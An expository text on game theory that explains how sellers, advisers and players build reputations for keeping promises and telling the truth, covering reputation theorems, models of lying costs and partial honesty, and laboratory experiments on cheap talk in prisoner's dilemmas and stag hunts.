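The honest type can announce only actions that could turn out to be possible, while the opportunistic type can also announce actions it knows to be impossible. An honest seller still cares about its own payoff, so it may announce low quality in every round.

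### What honesty is worth when costs change

In the main example, the seller's costs are low in half of the rounds and high in the other half. The payoffs in low-cost rounds are those of the trust game, and in high-cost rounds supplying high quality costs the seller two units more. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Low costs, buyer trusts | Low costs, buyer stays away | High costs, buyer trusts | High costs, buyer stays away |
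|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Low quality | 2, −3 | 0, 0 | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

A seller that always supplies high quality, and is always trusted, earns 1 in low-cost rounds and −1 in high-cost rounds. Its average is 0, the same as if it offered low quality and nobody bought, so it gains nothing from this reputation.

The seller would do better to supply high quality only when costs are low. But if it does so without announcing anything, it supplies high quality only half the time. This is below the buyers' trust threshold of 0.6, so they stay away. The seller can solve this problem by announcing in each round which quality it will supply. If buyers believe it, it earns 1 in low-cost rounds by promising and delivering high quality. In high-cost rounds it announces low quality, the buyer stays away, and it earns 0, so its average is 0.5.

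Buyers get an average of 1 under this arrangement. They would get 2 from a seller that always supplied high quality, but at these costs no seller has a reason to do so.

The advantage of honesty depends on how often costs are high. If costs are low in a fraction p of rounds, a trusted seller earns 2p − 1 by always supplying high quality and p by announcing its intentions honestly. At p = 0.8 these are 0.6 and 0.8, and they are equal when costs are always low. In the working-paper version, Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient seller who cannot make announcements may earn no more than 2p − 1 (or 0, if that is higher), even when buyers think it might be committed to high quality. Buyers who never learn past costs cannot excuse a seller for low quality in a high-cost round.

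### A perfect record that earns nothing

The seller is not guaranteed the 0.5. If both actions are always possible, it may earn 0 forever, no matter how patient it is. This happens in the equilibrium described earlier, where both types announce and deliver low quality and a promise of high quality only arouses suspicion.

Both types of seller keep their word in every round of this equilibrium, so buyers learn nothing about the seller's type from its perfect record, and its reputation stays where it started. The equilibrium would hold even if that reputation started at 0.99, because Bayes' rule doesn't limit what a buyer may infer from an announcement that neither type was expected to make.

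An honest seller cannot correct the buyers' mistake by example. If it promises high quality in a low-cost round and delivers, it gets −1 because the buyer has stayed away. The next buyer sees one more "kept" after a string of them and cannot tell that this promise was different.

The working paper derives equilibria of this kind for a broad class of games in which effort lowers the long-lived player's payoff, being trusted raises it, and partners are more willing to trust when effort is higher. The class includes models of monetary policy and of taxes on capital. In every game in the class, a long-lived player that might be honest can be held to the lowest payoff its partners can impose.

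### The theorem

Uncertainty about which actions are possible eliminates these equilibria. A contractor may fall ill and be unable to do good work. During a regulatory inspection, the penalty for bad work may be so large that the contractor has no real choice but to do good work. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient seller of either type earns at least its commitment payoff, less an arbitrarily small margin, in every equilibrium if two conditions hold:

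- Every possible set of actions is sometimes the set the seller can choose from. In particular, each action is sometimes the only one possible.
- When the seller makes its announcement, it knows which actions are possible with probability close to 1.

The commitment payoff here is an average over rounds. In each round, the seller takes the best available action given its costs, and the buyer believes that it will. If only high quality is possible in a tenth of rounds and only low quality in another tenth, whatever the costs, this average falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

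The theorem needed its own proof because the honest type is not committed to a particular action. In the older results opportunists copy the committed type, but an opportunist who copied the honest type might be copying a seller who always announces low quality.

### Why forced actions help

Suppose for now that the seller always knows what is possible when it makes its announcement, so an honest seller never breaks its word. An honest seller must promise high quality whenever nothing else is possible, so it makes this promise in at least a tenth of rounds, and buyers can no longer treat the promise as proof of opportunism. Even if an opportunist promised high quality every time, hearing the promise would divide the odds of honesty by at most 10. Once the record has raised those odds to 15 to 1, a promise of high quality leaves them at 1.5 to 1 or better, which is a probability of at least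 0.6, so the buyer trusts.

Before that point, there may be rounds in which buyers would distrust a promise of high quality. Opportunists' behavior has to justify this distrust, which is why an honest record is valuable. In a tenth of rounds, an opportunist can supply only high quality. If it announced low quality, it breaks its word. If it promised high quality, it keeps its word, but buyers distrust such promises only if at least 40% of them are broken, so opportunists must break at least two in other rounds for every three they keep. In either case, opportunists break their word in at least one round in 15. A seller that keeps its word in a round of distrust therefore multiplies the odds that it is honest by at least 15/14.

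A seller with a reputation of 0.1 starts with odds of 1 to 9. At a factor of 15/14 per round of distrust, the odds pass 15 to 1 after at most 72 such rounds. The odds cannot fall in the other rounds, because an honest seller always keeps its word. The same calculation gives the following limits when forced actions are rarer.

| Chance that high quality is the only possible action (and the same for low) | Seller's commitment payoff | Most rounds of distrust | Their largest weight in the average at δ = 0.999 | At δ = 0.9999 |
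|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 72 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 166 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.49 | 1,078 | 66% | 10% |

These numbers are upper bounds, and the true ones may be much lower. They do show that the guarantee can require far more patience than a reputation for always supplying high quality, where the same prior allowed only four rounds of distrust. When forced actions are rare, the seller loses little from them directly, but buyers can distrust its promises in more rounds. If forced actions never happen, there is no limit on those rounds and the seller may earn nothing.

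A seller benefits from losing some of its choices because buyers then expect an honest seller to make each announcement some of the time. The working paper extends the result to a seller that chooses its effort, sees the quality of the product and then reports that quality. The seller can secure its commitment payoff if any level of effort can lead to any quality, because an honest seller will then sometimes have to report each quality. If effort determines quality exactly, the equilibrium without trust returns.

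### Promises that become impossible to keep

A contractor may promise good work in good faith and then be unable to deliver. Lincoln Electric had similar trouble with its promise to share profits. The working paper gives another example, the investment bank First Boston, where many senior staff left after bonuses fell short of what they had been promised. In the model, a broken promise is recorded the same way whether the seller could not keep it or chose not to.

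Because of these accidents, a sincere seller can lose reputation by making more ambitious promises than the honest type would, a difficulty that older reputation models do not have. Suppose both actions look possible, but high quality fails in 2% of cases and low quality in 1%. If the honest type in equilibrium plays safe and announces low quality, it breaks 1% of its promises. A seller that promises high quality and sincerely tries to deliver it breaks 2%. If opportunists also break 2% in these rounds, the sincere seller's record looks like theirs, and the odds observers give to its being honest shrink by about 0.4% per round on average.

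Fudenberg and colleagues get around this by dividing rounds into good and bad. In a good round, buyers would respond to any announcement as if it were true. In a bad round, there is at least one announcement that they would not believe. They then consider a seller that follows a mixed plan:

- In good rounds, it announces the action that pays best if believed, and takes that action if it can.
- In bad rounds, it copies whatever the honest type does in equilibrium.

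The proof tracks the logarithm of the odds that the seller is honest, so that updates add instead of multiplying. In good rounds this number can fall only slightly on average, because honest sellers and the seller following the plan both keep nearly all their promises. In bad rounds it must rise on average, because buyers disbelieve an announcement only if opportunists break their word fairly often, and the seller is behaving exactly like the honest type.

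In the example above, the average fall in a good round is at most 0.0039. If opportunists break at least 10% of their promises in bad rounds and the honest type breaks 1%, the average rise in a bad round is at least 0.071, enough to offset about 18 good rounds. If more than about 5% of rounds were bad, the log odds would climb steadily. But above a certain level buyers believe every announcement, so bad rounds would stop. The long-run share of bad rounds therefore cannot exceed about 5%.

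In general, if the log odds rise by at least a on average in bad rounds and fall by at most b on average in good rounds, the share of bad rounds is at most b/(a + b) in the long run. If promises fail a tenth as often in the example, at rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the share drops to about 0.4%. This is why the seller must nearly always know what it can do. The proof uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to show that the log odds are very unlikely to stay far from their expected path for long.

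Unlike in the older models, the total number of bad rounds has no limit. Accidents keep damaging the reputation, so distrust can return at any time, but periods of distrust make up a small share of the relationship.

The theorem also makes the technical assumption that, when the seller is unsure what is possible, every action it might announce has some chance of failing by accident. If high quality could fail but low quality could not, an honest type that always played safe would never break its word, and the first failed promise of high quality would destroy a sincere seller's reputation.

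### How far the guarantee reaches

Fudenberg and colleagues show that the theorem holds even with imperfect records, as long as a report of "kept" is more likely after a kept promise than after a broken one. Word of mouth, for example, is often wrong, and a buyer may hear that a seller broke its word when it didn't. Such errors slow learning in both good and bad rounds, but the ratio between the two stays large when the seller rarely misjudges what it can do. The theorem also allows for many types with different payoffs, including people who dislike lying to different degrees.

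The model draws costs and possible actions afresh each round, but a contractor who is ill this week is likely to be ill next week. Fudenberg and colleagues do not know whether their result holds when conditions are correlated across rounds. They also assume that the seller's type never changes and that the seller cannot erase its record.

The guarantee covers the payoffs of both opportunists and honest sellers, but it doesn't imply that opportunists keep their promises. Announcing low quality and then delivering it costs a seller nothing extra, yet it adds the same entry to the record as keeping an expensive promise of high quality. An opportunist can build up a good record this way and exploit it later by breaking a promise, much as the enemy in Sobel's model tells the truth while the stakes are small. Buyers who understand the game allow for this when they read a record, but they may still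 be cheated in a particular round.

### When partners see too much

Buyers in the model see very little, but showing them more can hurt an honest-looking seller. Fudenberg and colleagues construct an example in which buyers see every past announcement and action, and a patient opportunist earns less than its commitment payoff. The opportunist's and the buyer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer stays away |
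|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer's payoffs are the same with an honest seller, but an honest seller gets 0 whatever happens, so it is willing to announce anything. With probability ε only one action is possible, and it is equally likely to be high or low quality. The seller always knows which actions are possible before it speaks.

If the opportunist could commit itself, it would supply high quality whenever possible. It would earn 2 in those rounds and 1 in the fraction ε/2 of rounds when it could supply only low quality, so its commitment payoff is 2(1 − ε/2) + ε/2, or 2 − ε/2. But if buyers initially put the probability of honesty at one half or less, and ε is below 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which a patient opportunist earns only 7/4. At ε = 0.1, that is 1.75 instead of 1.95.

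The equilibrium relies on honest sellers promising high quality as rarely as they can. Early in the relationship, the honest type promises it only when it has no alternative, which happens with probability ε/2. Otherwise it announces low quality, and it delivers what it announces. The opportunist also keeps its word at this stage but promises high quality twice as often, so a kept promise of high quality halves the odds that the seller is honest. At ε = 0.1, a kept promise of low quality raises those odds by less than 6%, so it takes about 13 of them to offset one kept promise of high quality.

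A seller that promises and delivers high quality in every round earns 2 per round at first, but buyers come to see it as a probable opportunist. They eventually trust its promises only about three-quarters of the time, and its payoff falls to about 1.5 per round. In rounds where it announces low quality to look honest, it earns 1.

If buyers saw only a seller's record of keeping its word, they could not hold its ambitious promises against it in later rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues find that the guarantee also holds if each buyer can see the details of a limited number of past rounds. An unlimited history undermines it, because evidence from what the seller chose to promise can build up without end.

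The example is a special case in which the honest type has no interest in the outcome and the opportunist loses only about a tenth of its commitment payoff. The same game may also have better equilibria. But the example shows that a seller cannot always secure its commitment payoff by keeping its promises, even in full public view.

### When partners need to know the facts

The guarantee fails more severely if the right response to an action depends on something only the long-lived player knows. For example, suppose an adviser can give a client one of two treatments. The client has one of two equally likely conditions, and only the adviser can tell which. The client gains 2 from the right treatment and loses 3 from the wrong one. The adviser earns 2 for the right treatment, 3 for the wrong one and nothing if the client stays away. The payoffs come from another example by Fudenberg and colleagues.

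An adviser who could commit to the right treatment would earn 2. But suppose that both types announce the second treatment whenever they can give it, whatever the client's condition, and always do as they announced. The treatment is then right half the time, and accepting it is worth (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5 to the client. Clients can predict what the adviser will do, but they stay away because they don't know whether it would help them. The adviser gets 0, even though it has never broken its word.

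An adviser in this position might try to build a reputation for reporting facts truthfully, which works differently from a reputation for keeping promises. A fact has only one true report, but a speaker could announce and carry out many different intentions. If partners can later check the facts, a true report never makes the speaker look less honest, but a kept promise can, as it did in the 7/4 example.

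Partners often cannot check reports of facts, while they can compare an announced action with what the speaker did. A true report may also lack what the listener needs to know. In the trust game, a seller could truthfully report its costs in every round and still supply low quality, and there is an equilibrium in which buyers ignore the reports and stay away. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the seller can safely report its costs as well as announce its action if later buyers can check both.

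### Private costs of lying

Models of factual reports also allow more types between complete honesty and complete opportunism. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) studies a sender who alone knows how much they dislike lying. One of its motivating cases is an estate agent who earns a commission whenever a client buys. Suppose 30% of houses are good buys. A client gains 1 by buying a good house and loses 1 by buying a bad one. The agent gains 1 from any sale but bears a psychological cost c for each false recommendation. Every client can see how all earlier recommendations turned out.

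An agent who always tells the truth sells 30% of the time and earns 0.3. It would earn more if it could commit to recommending every good house and three in seven of the bad ones. Half of the recommended houses would then be good, so clients would be just willing to buy. The agent would sell 60% of the time and lie 30%. With c = 0.2, it would earn 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

If clients know the agent's cost of lying and it is below 1, the agent can never average more than 0.3 in equilibrium. Clients follow its recommendations only if it admits that some houses are bad, and it admits this only if doing so is at least as good for it as lying. In the rounds when clients follow its recommendations, it therefore does no better than if it admitted to every bad house.

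Uncertainty about the agent's conscience changes this. Pei shows that the highest average payoff for a very patient agent depends on its own cost and on the highest cost that clients consider possible. Call that highest cost C and the chance of a good house p. When C is below 1, the highest payoff is

p × [1 + (C − c) / (2p + C(1 − 2p))].

For an agent with c = 0.2 and p = 0.3, this gives the following.

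| Highest lying cost clients think possible | Agent's highest average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (its true cost) | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 |

The payoff approaches 0.54 as C approaches 1. The formula does not include the probability of the most scrupulous type. A rarer type takes longer to imitate, but a very patient agent gives almost no weight to that delay. In the equilibria Pei constructs, the agent mixes lies with admissions. Each admission raises its reputation, and each lie lowers it and uses up some of the profit the agent can still make from lying.

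This result is weaker than the theorem on promises, because it describes the agent's best equilibrium and does not guarantee that payoff in every equilibrium. Clients gain 0.3 per round on average from a truthful agent but 0 from one that achieves its ideal mixture, because that agent's reputation allows it to lie as often as they will tolerate.

Clients may be better off if they think a really scrupulous agent is possible. An agent whose cost of lying exceeds 1 prefers to tell the truth when clients believe it, and Pei calls such types ethical. A less ethical agent can earn its ideal payoff only by hiding among ethical agents who sometimes lie too, and they must have some incentive to do so. Suppose the only ethical type has a cost of 1.5. If the agent can only make recommendations, there is then an equilibrium in which the less ethical types earn close to their ideal payoffs. Add a possible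 type with a cost of 5, and no such equilibrium exists. The type with a cost of 1.5 could now imitate the more scrupulous one and be well paid for lying less. It will no longer lie often enough to give the others cover. (Pei's condition is that the highest cost, multiplied by the amount by which the lowest ethical cost exceeds 1, must be no more than 2.)

The effect disappears if the agent can also send a separate message that does not directly affect its payoff, whether true or false. The agent can then declare at the start whether it is ethical, and in the equilibrium Pei constructs, it has no reason to lie about this.

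### Reputations for partial honesty

A sender may also want to be known for telling the truth most of the time. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) consider a health agency that wants the public to take precautions whether or not the risk of infection is high. The public does so only if it thinks the probability of high risk is at least 50%. If the risk is high a quarter of the time, the agency's ideal is to warn in every high-risk period and in a third of low-risk ones. Half of its warnings are then justified, and people take precautions half of the time, rather than the quarter of the time they would if the agency were always truthful.

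The public thinks the agency may be a fixed type that raises false alarms at a certain rate below a third. Otherwise it is strategic. Mathevet and colleagues describe the equilibrium that is best for the strategic agency, using computation where they could not prove what they needed. The agency's behaviour depends on its reputation for being the fixed type:

- When its reputation is very high, it warns in every period, and the public still believes it.
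- At intermediate levels, it raises false alarms at random. Each one lowers its reputation by enough to cancel what it gained from the alarm.
- When its reputation is low, losing more of it is too weak a deterrent. After a false alarm, the agency must also move to an equilibrium that is worse for it than its reputation would allow.

As the agency becomes more patient, the first and last of these cases shrink, and its rate of false alarms approaches one third at almost every level of reputation, even if the fixed type raises false alarms in only 20% of low-risk periods. The agency benefits from being mistaken for the more honest type, but it raises false alarms more often than that type does, which gradually reveals the difference. Each false alarm multiplies the odds that the agency is the fixed type by 0.2 ÷ (1/3) = 0.6, and each accurate all-clear multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ (2/3) = 1.2. Over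 many low-risk periods, the odds shrink by about 5% per period.

If the fixed type raised false alarms 30% of the time, the odds would shrink by only about 0.3% per low-risk period. A very patient agency therefore prefers to be taken for this type. But the two patterns of behaviour are then so similar that an accurate all-clear raises the odds by only 5%, so the agency has to wait much longer to benefit from its honesty. In computed examples with δ at 0.9 and 0.95, the strategic sender did better with the 20% type than with the 30% type at every reputation up to 0.85. Mathevet and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed level of patience, imitating a type close enough to the ideal gives the agency little more than always telling the truth would, unless its reputation is already extremely high.

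## Announcements when both sides must choose to cooperate

A buyer who expects high quality does best by trusting the seller, so a seller can profit from a good record even though each buyer plays only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, a record of cooperating helps much less, because a partner who plays only once will defect anyway. Against such partners, a player called Ben would earn 0 by committing to cooperate and 1 by committing to defect. His commitment payoff is therefore 1, which he can get without any reputation.

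Ben would gain more from a reputation for answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. That reputation helps him only with a partner he will meet again, so both players now have to be long-lived.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Suppose Ana and Ben play the dilemma for a fixed number of rounds that both know, and value all rounds equally. If neither has any doubt about the other's type, they defect throughout, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store game. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for many rounds.

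Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explained this by making one player slightly unsure of the other's type. Ana thinks there is a small probability q that Ben can play only *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying his partner's previous move. Otherwise, Ben is an opportunist.

The reasoning again works backward from the last round, in which Ana and an opportunistic Ben both defect. He also defects in the second-to-last round, because Ana will defect in the last round whatever he does.

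Ana's choice in that round depends on q. Suppose she cooperated in the previous round, so a tit-for-tat Ben will cooperate in this one. If she cooperates again, she gets 3 from him now and 5 in the last round, when she defects, but from an opportunist she gets 0 and then 1. If she defects now, she gets 5 and then 1 from tit-for-tat, and 1 in each round from an opportunist. Her expected total payoff is 7q + 1 if she cooperates and 4q + 2 if she defects, so she cooperates if q is above 1/3.

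When more rounds remain, an opportunistic Ben has something to lose by defecting. If he defects just after Ana has cooperated, she knows that he is not a tit-for-tat player. The remaining rounds are then an ordinary finite dilemma, in which each of them earns 1 per round. As long as he keeps copying tit-for-tat, she may keep cooperating.

Kreps and colleagues worked out how many rounds must remain before imitation is certain to pay. Their argument is easier to follow if payoffs are measured as gains over the 1 per round from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation then gains each player 2, cheating a cooperator gains 4, and being cheated loses 1. With n rounds left:

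1. Ana can cooperate until Ben first defects, and defect from then on. This gains her 2n against tit-for-tat and loses her at most 1 against an opportunist, so she can expect at least 2qn − 1.
2. If Ana has just defected, she needs a round to win back a tit-for-tat partner, and can expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 2.
3. If an opportunistic Ben plays tit-for-tat, Ana can cheat him at most once more than he cheats her. His total is therefore within 5 of hers, and he can expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 7.
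4. If Ben defects on a cooperating Ana, he gains at most 4 now and nothing later. If he cooperates, he loses at most 1 now and then has n − 1 rounds left, which by the third step makes his total at least 2q(n − 2) − 8.

Cooperating is certainly better when 2q(n − 2) − 8 is more than 4, or when n is more than 2 + 6/q, which is 62 rounds at q = 0.1. Until then an opportunist behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Ana learns nothing about him and q stays at 0.1.

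Ana might still defect now and then, but Ben retaliates each time and she ends up worse off than if she had cooperated. This limits how often she can defect in equilibrium. For q = 0.1, the argument gives an upper bound of a little over 300 rounds in which either player defects, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. If no other equilibrium is better for both players than the one they are in, they cooperate until about the last 63 rounds.

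These limits are loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out. If Ana were almost sure that Ben played tit-for-tat, the formula would still allow defection in the last nine rounds, when in fact she would defect only in the last one. The limits also grow quickly as the doubt shrinks, to 602 rounds at q = 0.01 and 6,002 at q = 0.001. (In the trust game, dividing the prior by ten added only four or five rounds of distrust.)

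In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the model with human subjects and concluded that it seemed to predict the subjects' behaviour well.

Ana and Ben can cooperate even if Ana has no doubt about Ben's type. Suppose she knows that he is an opportunist, but he isn't sure that she knows. He plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if he had succeeded because she also profits from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can survive further layers of uncertainty about who knows what, as long as it never becomes common knowledge that Ben is not a tit-for-tat player.

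But how much the players cooperate depends on what they are unsure about. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria with much less cooperation. Even if both players were certain they shared this preference, they would be in a situation like the stag hunt, where each cooperates only if it expects the other to. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect in every round.

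### Why patience on both sides weakens the guarantee

The fixed last round helps Ben's reputation because, once Ana knows that he is an opportunist, there is only one way to play the rest of the game, and it is bad for him. Without a last round, the game can continue in many ways, and Ana's expectations about how it will continue can undo his reputation.

The floor on a patient seller's payoff relied on buyers who cared only about the present round. If Ana is patient, she may refuse to respond to Ben's good behaviour because she fears a later punishment for responding or expects a later reward for holding out. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, describe two sources of this fear in the earlier literature. Ben might be another committed type that punishes her for responding, or an opportunist who punishes her for it after revealing his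 type.

They cite a 1997 result by Cripps and Thomas that limits this guarantee. It covers most games with simultaneous moves in which two equally patient players see each other's actions. Even with a small chance of a committed type, any feasible payoffs that give both players at least what they could secure alone can still be equilibrium payoffs, provided the players are patient enough. The guarantee still holds if Ana is sufficiently less patient than Ben, or in certain special games, such as those where the action Ben would most like to commit to is also his best action whatever Ana does. The prisoner's dilemma is one of these games, but the action is defection, which guarantees him a payoff of only 1.

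Atakan and Ekmekci found that noise can help here. If Ana never cooperates, she never sees how Ben would respond. But if Ben sees her actions imperfectly, so that any signal can follow any action, he will sometimes respond as though she had cooperated. She then learns his whole pattern of behaviour whatever she does. With even a little noise, a patient Ben can secure his best payoff in a wider class of games, though in some of them he must imitate a committed type with a very complicated strategy.

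The wider class consists mainly of games in which Ben's best outcome leaves Ana with more than the minimum she could secure alone. The dilemma isn't one of them, because Ben's best outcome that still gives Ana her minimum of 1 leaves her with exactly that. He would cheat her in two-thirds of the rounds and cooperate in the rest, for an average of about 4.33. These theorems therefore don't imply that two patient players will cooperate in an indefinitely repeated dilemma.

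### Two uses for talk

An announcement can help the players settle on a cooperative equilibrium when several equilibria exist, as in the stag hunt, the second model of Kreps and colleagues, and the repeated dilemma when δ is comfortably high.

Announcements have a different use when actions sometimes go wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben both play tit-for-tat, and Ben defects once by accident. Ana retaliates in the next round while Ben goes back to cooperating, then Ben retaliates while she cooperates, and so on. Their payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 each, until another accident changes the pattern. If accidents keep happening at a fixed rate, however low, the pair ends up spending a quarter of its time in each cell of the payoff table, and each player averages 2.25 instead of 3.

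Ben could stop the first round of retaliation by telling Ana that he had meant to cooperate, if she believed him. But Aumann's objection applies here too, because he would want her to believe this just as much if he had meant to defect.

### Words against deeds

Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, studied how people combine what a partner promises with what that partner did last time. They ran 12 sessions of 20 participants each, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Everyone played ten rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and Chicken, a game in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Participants had a new partner in every round, so no one could reward or punish a partner later.

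In each pair, a sender announced an intended action. The receiver saw the announcement and what the sender had done to the previous partner. In half of the sessions, the receiver also saw the sender's previous announcement and so could tell whether the sender had lied. The first three rows of the table come from an earlier experiment by Duffy and Feltovich with the same games, and the other rows come from this one.

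| What receivers saw | Cooperation in the dilemma | Cooperation in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 61% |
| Announcement | 40% | 84% |
| Previous action | 40% | 76% |
| Announcement and previous action | 35% | 78% |
| Announcement, previous action and previous announcement | 39% | 82% |

In the dilemma, seeing either an announcement or a previous action nearly doubled cooperation from the 22% observed without any information. With both, the rate was not significantly different from 22%. In both the dilemma and the stag hunt, outcomes were about as good as with one signal when the announcement and the action were consistent, and about as poor as with none when they conflicted.

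How often senders told the truth depended on the game, and in two of the games it also rose when receivers could detect lies.

| Game | Announcements that were true | The same, when receivers could detect lies |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 89% | 90% |
| Chicken | 73% | 81% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 64% |

The figures for the dilemma combine announcements of defection, which were true about 85% of the time, with promises of cooperation, which were true only 45% of the time, or 55% when receivers could detect lies. Still, a sender who promised to cooperate was more than three times as likely to do so as one who announced defection. This difference is far larger than the theory of a single announcement allows. The prospect of showing a record to the next partner doesn't explain the difference either if players are purely selfish, because they know which round is the last.

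In the dilemma, senders' past actions were a better guide overall to what they would do than their announcements were. A sender's action matched the previous one 73% of the time, or 82% in the sessions where receivers could detect lies. But after controlling for other influences, Duffy and Feltovich found that senders who had defected and now promised to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than those who had cooperated and now announced defection. Receivers in the dilemma didn't notice this difference.

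Receivers also cooperated 38% of the time after a promise and 11% of the time after an announcement of defection, although defecting had a higher payoff in both cases. They were apparently reciprocating the cooperation they expected, not just choosing the reply with the highest payoff for themselves.

### Claiming that a defection was an accident

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested the second use of talk by having 312 participants at the University of Nottingham play repeated dilemmas. Each intended action had a one in eight chance of being reversed, and after each round there was a seven in eight chance of another with the same partner. In half of the sessions, participants sent a message with each action, either "I chose A" (the cooperative action) or "I chose B". The partner saw the message and the resulting action, but not the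 action the participant had intended.

Cooperating gave the partner a benefit worth twice the cooperator's cost in some sessions and 1.5 times the cost in others. This difference decides whether a simple threat can support cooperation. Suppose both players use a trigger strategy. Accidents will also set it off unless partners can see each other's intentions. The table shows the expected gain over permanent defection, with the cost of cooperating set to 1.

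| | Benefit twice the cost | Benefit 1.5 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cooperating, partner sees only actions | 2.27 | 1.14 |
| Defect once, partner sees only actions | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| Keep cooperating, partner sees intentions | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| Defect once, partner sees intentions | 1.50 | 1.13 |

When partners see only actions, accidents soon end cooperation, and in the version with the lower benefit, a player does better by cheating first. If messages were always true, partners would in effect see intentions, and cooperation would be an equilibrium in both versions by a wide margin. But players can lie, and Arechar and colleagues note that allowing messages does not change the game's equilibria in non-random strategies.

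| Intended cooperation | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Higher benefit, first round | 47% | 60% |
| Higher benefit, all rounds | 33% | 44% |
| Lower benefit, first round | 39% | 28% |
| Lower benefit, all rounds | 25% | 21% |

Messages raised cooperation when the benefit was higher. When the benefit was lower, messages seem to have reduced cooperation, but the drop was only marginally significant in the first round and not significant overall. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that a claim of good intentions is not credible when no reasonably simple equilibrium supports cooperation, and that it may even have made participants more suspicious.

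Most messages were true, 78% with the higher benefit and 68% with the lower, though almost everyone lied at least once. The share of true messages was larger with the higher benefit because there were more cooperators, who almost never lied. Participants who meant to defect admitted it about 60% of the time in both versions.

An excuse was much less reliable than the average message. When a partner's action came out as defection but the message claimed cooperation, the claim was true only 24% of the time with the higher benefit and 8% with the lower. Cooperators seldom needed the excuse because only one in eight of their actions came out as defection, while defectors could use it nearly every time.

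Participants seem to have understood this fairly well. The next table shows how often they cooperated after a partner's defection, depending on what the partner claimed and what happened in the round before.

| Partner's last two rounds | Higher benefit | Lower benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated and said so, then defected but claimed to have cooperated | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated and said so, then admitted defecting | 29% | 14% |
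| Defected but claimed to have cooperated, twice | 16% | 7% |

A good record made the excuse more believable, but using it twice in a row largely destroyed its effect. A Bayesian would respond in much the same way, since the chance of two accidents in a row is only 1 in 64.

The opening behavior that earned more also differed between the two versions. With the lower benefit, the fifth of participants who usually opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.43 per round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. With the higher benefit, those who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the rest. In an earlier experiment that Arechar and colleagues discuss, the experimenters revealed partners' true intentions. Most participants then ignored their partners' actions and responded only to the intentions, and cooperation rose wherever this information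 made cooperation an equilibrium. Unverified messages produced only part of these effects.

### Talking before every round

Two fixed messages leave no room to agree on a plan, make a threat or apologize. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let participants chat freely instead. Their design crossed three amounts of talk (none, a chat before the first round, or a chat before every round) with three kinds of monitoring:

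- Under perfect monitoring, players saw each other's actions.
- Under imperfect public monitoring, they saw noisy signals of both players' actions, and each knew what signal the other had received.
- Under imperfect private monitoring, each saw only a noisy signal of the partner's action and did not know what the partner had seen.

Private monitoring makes accidents especially hard to repair. If Ben cooperates but Ana receives a signal of defection, he doesn't know anything has gone wrong, so her retaliation looks unprovoked to him. Without talk, no equilibrium in non-random strategies supports cooperation under these conditions. But if Ana tells Ben what she saw, they both know what she is reacting to.

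A chat before the first round produced very high initial cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, that one chat was enough to keep cooperation high. With noisy signals, cooperation declined much faster after a single chat and stayed high only when participants could talk before every round. In the 2018 working-paper version, Dvorak and Fehrler report that talk also made participants slower to punish and more willing to forgive. Under private monitoring, many participants truthfully told their partners what signals they had received.

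Agreeing on a plan at the start therefore seems to let players choose an equilibrium, while they seem to need to keep talking to deal with accidents. This fits the two uses of announcements, but free chat combines so many things that it is hard to tell which of them helped. A warm exchange before each round might help even if nobody reported a signal.

The effect of talking may also depend on whether the other player is a person or an AI system. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compared human pairs from this experiment with people who played against an AI system. Talking before every round substantially raised cooperation between people but had no detectable effect when people played against the AI system.

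### Large populations with changing partners

Two players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, but in a large population a cheater may not meet the same partner again for a very long time, so others have to do the punishing. Duffy and Feltovich describe a 1995 model by Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite in which every player carries a visible status that changes with its behaviour. New partners punish a player with a bad status, so cooperation can be an equilibrium even if no pair meets twice.

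If players can't see any status or recognize one another, they can still respond to being cheated by defecting on whomever they meet next. Those partners then do the same, and defection spreads until everyone is defecting. In a population of purely self-interested players, the fear of starting this spread can deter the first defection.

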